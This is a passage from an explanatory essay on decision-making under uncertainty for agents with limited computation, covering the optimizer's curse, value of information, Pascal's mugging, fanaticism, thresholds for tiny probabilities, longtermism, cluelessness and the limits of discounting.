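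The optimizer's curse is weaker when the plans' true values are further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler correct an error in their simulation of three plans with evenly spaced true values. If the values are one unit apart, the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as they first reported. If they are three units apart, it picks the best plan 98% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.07. Errors that all the estimates share also do less harm. For example, a wrong traffic forecast that makes every route look five minutes faster doesn't favour any of them.

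The remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, as Gabaix and Laibson's agent does with its noisy simulations. If the prior has mean m and variance V, and the estimate s has error variance N, the corrected estimate is

m + (s − m) × V/(V + N)

The table applies this formula to three plans, with m = 0 and V = 1.

| When the plan pays off | First estimate | Standard deviation of error | Corrected estimate |
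|---|---|---|---|
| Next week | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| In ten years | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| In a century | 5 | 3 | 0.5 |

The correction reverses the ranking because long-range plans have the most error in their projections and so need the largest correction. If all the errors were the same size, the correction would not change the ranking, but it could still show that even the best plan isn't worth carrying out.

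A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on nine others can be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of these is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so the accurately labeled box is the best choice.

Smith and Winkler prove that the correction removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the agent should get the prior, which matters most for distant outcomes. Mudd (2026) reports in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a method of this type reduced bias in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But a company can check its priors against many past results, whereas nobody has a record of how thousand-year plans turned out. Plans for the next century might also vary more in their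 true value, because more is at stake. If V were 100 for such plans instead of 1, the corrected estimate in the last row would be 4.6, and the century plan would win.

Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error, measured in standard deviations, and still reach that minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the three plans can tolerate errors of 3, 2.5 and 1.5, so next week's plan is best, but with a minimum of 1.5, the ten-year plan is best. The agent still has to justify the minimum, but it may find that easier than justifying a prior for the far future.

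### When to stop projecting

Under the value-of-computation rule, an agent should stop projecting and act when it doesn't expect further projection to improve its choice enough to justify the computation. A rough probability is therefore often enough. Suppose a precaution costs $10 and prevents a loss of $100 if a danger is real. The precaution is worthwhile if the danger's probability is above 10%. If the agent is sure that the probability is between 20% and 60%, it should take the precaution now, because a better estimate couldn't change the decision.

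If the true probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, an agent that finds out which it is will take the precaution only at 15%, where it gains 5. Finding out is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

If an action is irreversible, waiting for more information can be worthwhile even when acting now looks good. Suppose a town can build a sea wall for 100. There is a 60% chance that the sea will rise enough to make the wall worth 250, and otherwise it is worth nothing. A survey will show in a year whether the sea will rise that much, and the town's discount factor is 0.95.

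Build now: 0.6 × 250 − 100 = 50

Wait, then build only if the sea is rising: 0.95 × 0.6 × (250 − 100) = 85.5

The town should wait, because waiting lets it avoid spending 100 on a useless wall. Building now has a positive expected value if the sea has more than a 40% chance of rising, but it beats waiting only if that chance is above 93%. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this value of keeping an option open when a decision would permanently alter the environment.

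The result depends on the town learning something and being unable to undo its choice. If the town learned nothing from the survey, waiting would be worth only 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If it could return a useless wall after a year for a full refund, building now would be worth 88. Waiting can also be irreversible, because the town may lose the opportunity to build. If the chance of that is more than about 42%, the town should start now.

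### Pascal's mugging

These rules work well when the probabilities are moderate. In a 2009 story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over by magic. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise more. If Pascal gives the promise a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, an offer of 100 quadrillion happy days is worth 100 happy days on average, so by expected value he should hand over the wallet.

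One reply is that larger claims deserve more doubt. Suppose the standard deviation of the error in a claim is as large as the claim itself, and the prior again has mean 0 and variance 1. Claims of 1, 10 and 1,000 then have corrected values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. Past a certain size, a larger promise makes the offer less attractive. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this kind of argument in 2011 against taking huge estimates of a charity's value literally.

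This is probably the right answer to an actual mugger. But it relies on a prior that makes extreme values very rare, and it doesn't help if the agent has already allowed for every source of doubt and still finds a tiny probability of something vast.

### The case for following expected value

In *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), Wilkinson considers a donor who can either save one life for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. *Fanaticism* is the view that for any sure outcome, however good, and any probability, however small, some large enough finite prize at that probability would be better. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. Wilkinson argues that people should accept fanaticism even if they reject maximizing expected value as a general rule.

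*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

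Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory implies one of three unattractive conclusions: the agent should take the final ticket, the agent should refuse some swap however much larger the new prize is, or each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

Wilkinson's second argument is about scale. Suppose a theory prefers a sure benefit of 1 to a prize of any size with probability ε. If it prefers some prize with probability ε to a sure benefit of 0.001, then multiplying both options by 1,000 reverses the ranking, although nothing else about them has changed. If it doesn't, it must rank a trivial benefit at some probability above a vast benefit at an almost identical but lower probability. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

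People who put an upper limit on total value accept the first result, but they face the objection that the value of saving lives now would depend on how well the past went. If history has gone very well, the world is already near the limit, and saving a million lives now adds almost nothing. An agent would have to study ancient Egypt to know how much those lives matter. Wilkinson later defended a version of this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

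### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like the mugging will almost certainly end up worse off. The usual defence of expected value is that gains and losses average out over many choices, but Monton points out that a person lives only once and doesn't have time to make enough choices for that to happen.

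Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so fanatical bets will eventually succeed if enough people take them. But even if ten billion people each took a bet with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success every second for a century, the chance that at least one succeeded would be only about 27%. Wilkinson's reply therefore requires far more decision makers than there are people on Earth, though he thinks it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many.

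Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), argues from limited computation that an agent may ignore very small probabilities. No real agent can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a rule that lets it ignore outcomes with zero probability must also let it ignore those with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would also need a margin of error, which raises the limit to 2ε, then 3ε, until the agent may ignore everything. He also notes that Smith prefers a version in which the limit can vary between decisions. In a choice with finitely many outcomes, the agent can set the limit below the probability of the least likely one, and the rule then permits fanaticism.

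A worse problem with a fixed threshold is that its effect depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an offer of a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. An agent that applies the threshold to each way separately ignores them all and sees no value in the offer.

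The same thing happens with repeated risks. Suppose the yard robot ignores any probability below one in a million, and each delivery has a one-in-two-million chance of seriously injuring someone. The robot ignores the risk every time, but if a fleet of such robots makes ten million deliveries, the expected number of serious injuries is five. Applying the threshold to all the fleet's deliveries together fixes this example, but then someone has to decide how many deliveries count as one decision.

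*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists further drawbacks of ignoring unlikely states. The agent no longer distinguishes a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a far worse one with the same probability. It also refuses every bet on a state it has excluded, however good the terms.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called *tail discounting*. The agent ranks a plan's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties. This solves the problem of the ten happy years because dividing an outcome into similar ones doesn't move it to the end of the ranking. But it still rejects some of the devil's swaps, however large the prize. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary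 with context doesn't help.

All of these theories have serious problems. But a bounded agent usually has a more practical reason to distrust a probability of 10⁻²⁰: it can't estimate one that small. A small chance that its whole model is wrong would matter far more than the figure the model produces. This is a reason to correct the estimate, not to ignore every small risk. A one-in-a-million estimate based on millions of recorded journeys may be reliable.

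### How long do effects last?

A plan may succeed and still make little difference, because later events can undo it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models this for actions meant to benefit the very distant future. In his model, an action has a small probability p of putting the world in a better state, such as one where humanity survives this century. Each year after that, there is a risk r of an event that makes the action irrelevant, such as a disaster that wipes humanity out anyway.

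If the better state is worth v per year, the difference that the action makes is worth about

p × v/r

because its effects last for 1/r years on average. The risk matters much more if humanity spreads through space. The volume it can reach then grows with the cube of time, and if value grows in the same way, the total is proportional to 1/r⁴. Cutting the risk to a tenth makes the action 10,000 times as valuable.

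Nobody knows r, and its lowest possible values contribute most to the expected duration, just as the lowest possible rates dominate the average in Weitzman's work on uncertain discount rates. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 1% and a 1% chance that it is 0.001%. The expected duration is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,099 years, and about 91% of this comes from the unlikely case. If humanity spreads through space, almost all the expected value also comes from that case.

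Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks strong if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some views about what the future will be like, it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical outcomes. An agent that ignores such probabilities might therefore reject it.

### When the agent can't tell whether an action helps

Tarsney's model assumes that the agent knows which state is better. The philosopher Hilary Greaves asked in *Cluelessness* (2016) what an agent should do when it doesn't know. Almost any action has unforeseeable effects. Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may change when they meet other people and even which children are born. Greaves thinks such cases are mostly harmless, because the agent has no more reason to expect good unforeseeable effects from helping than from not helping. These effects cancel out in expectation,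 so the agent can act on the effects it knows about.

She finds other cases more troubling. Giving money to prevent malaria saves lives, but it may also change a country's population size, economy and politics. There are real arguments on both sides about whether these effects are good or bad, and the agent can't say how much weight each argument deserves. Suppose the direct benefit is 1, and reasonable estimates of the long-run effect run from −5 to 5. The total then lies between −4 and 6. Doubling the direct benefit only shifts this range to −3 to 7, so the agent still can't tell whether the donation helps overall.

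One reply is that an agent has to choose anyway, so it should settle on a best guess and maximise expected value. But guesses of 0.1 and −0.1 may be equally defensible and lead to opposite actions. Greaves and William MacAskill have since suggested looking for actions whose long-run effects are easier to predict, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because even these efforts can backfire.

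In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers one common rule for agents that can't settle on exact probabilities, which permits an option unless another is better on every reasonable estimate. He argues that this rule may not favour preventing malaria over granting wishes to sick children, although preventing malaria clearly does more direct good. An agent in this position has good reason to gather information and keep its options open, if it can expect to learn anything useful in time.

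### Why a discount rate can't replace doubt

Raising a constant discount rate correctly accounts for a constant yearly risk that the benefit disappears, as in the simplest form of Tarsney's model, but it works badly for most other kinds of uncertainty.

A discount rate gives all outcomes on the same date the same weight. Suppose two plans pay off in fifty years. One has a well-supported estimate of 2 and the other a speculative estimate of 5, with the same errors as the first and last plans in the earlier table. Any discount rate multiplies both estimates by the same number, so the speculative plan still looks better. Correcting for error lowers the estimates to 1.6 and 0.5, which makes the well-supported plan look better. A lower guidance discount factor helped the robot with the 64 routes only because the unreliable reward was further away than the reliable one.

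Delay is also a poor measure of how reliable a forecast is. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead, while nobody can predict next month's weather in detail. A discount rate of 3% a year reduces the weight given to the eclipse by 95% but barely reduces the weight given to next month's weather.

Discounting for uncertainty can push a decision in the wrong direction, because it shrinks harms as well as benefits. Suppose engineers think a store of nuclear waste has a 10% chance of leaking in year 500, and that a leak would do 1 billion of damage. That chance adds 100 million to the expected damage. If an analyst responds to the uncertainty by discounting at 3% a year, the discounted expected damage is only about 38, and almost any spending on a better seal looks wasteful.
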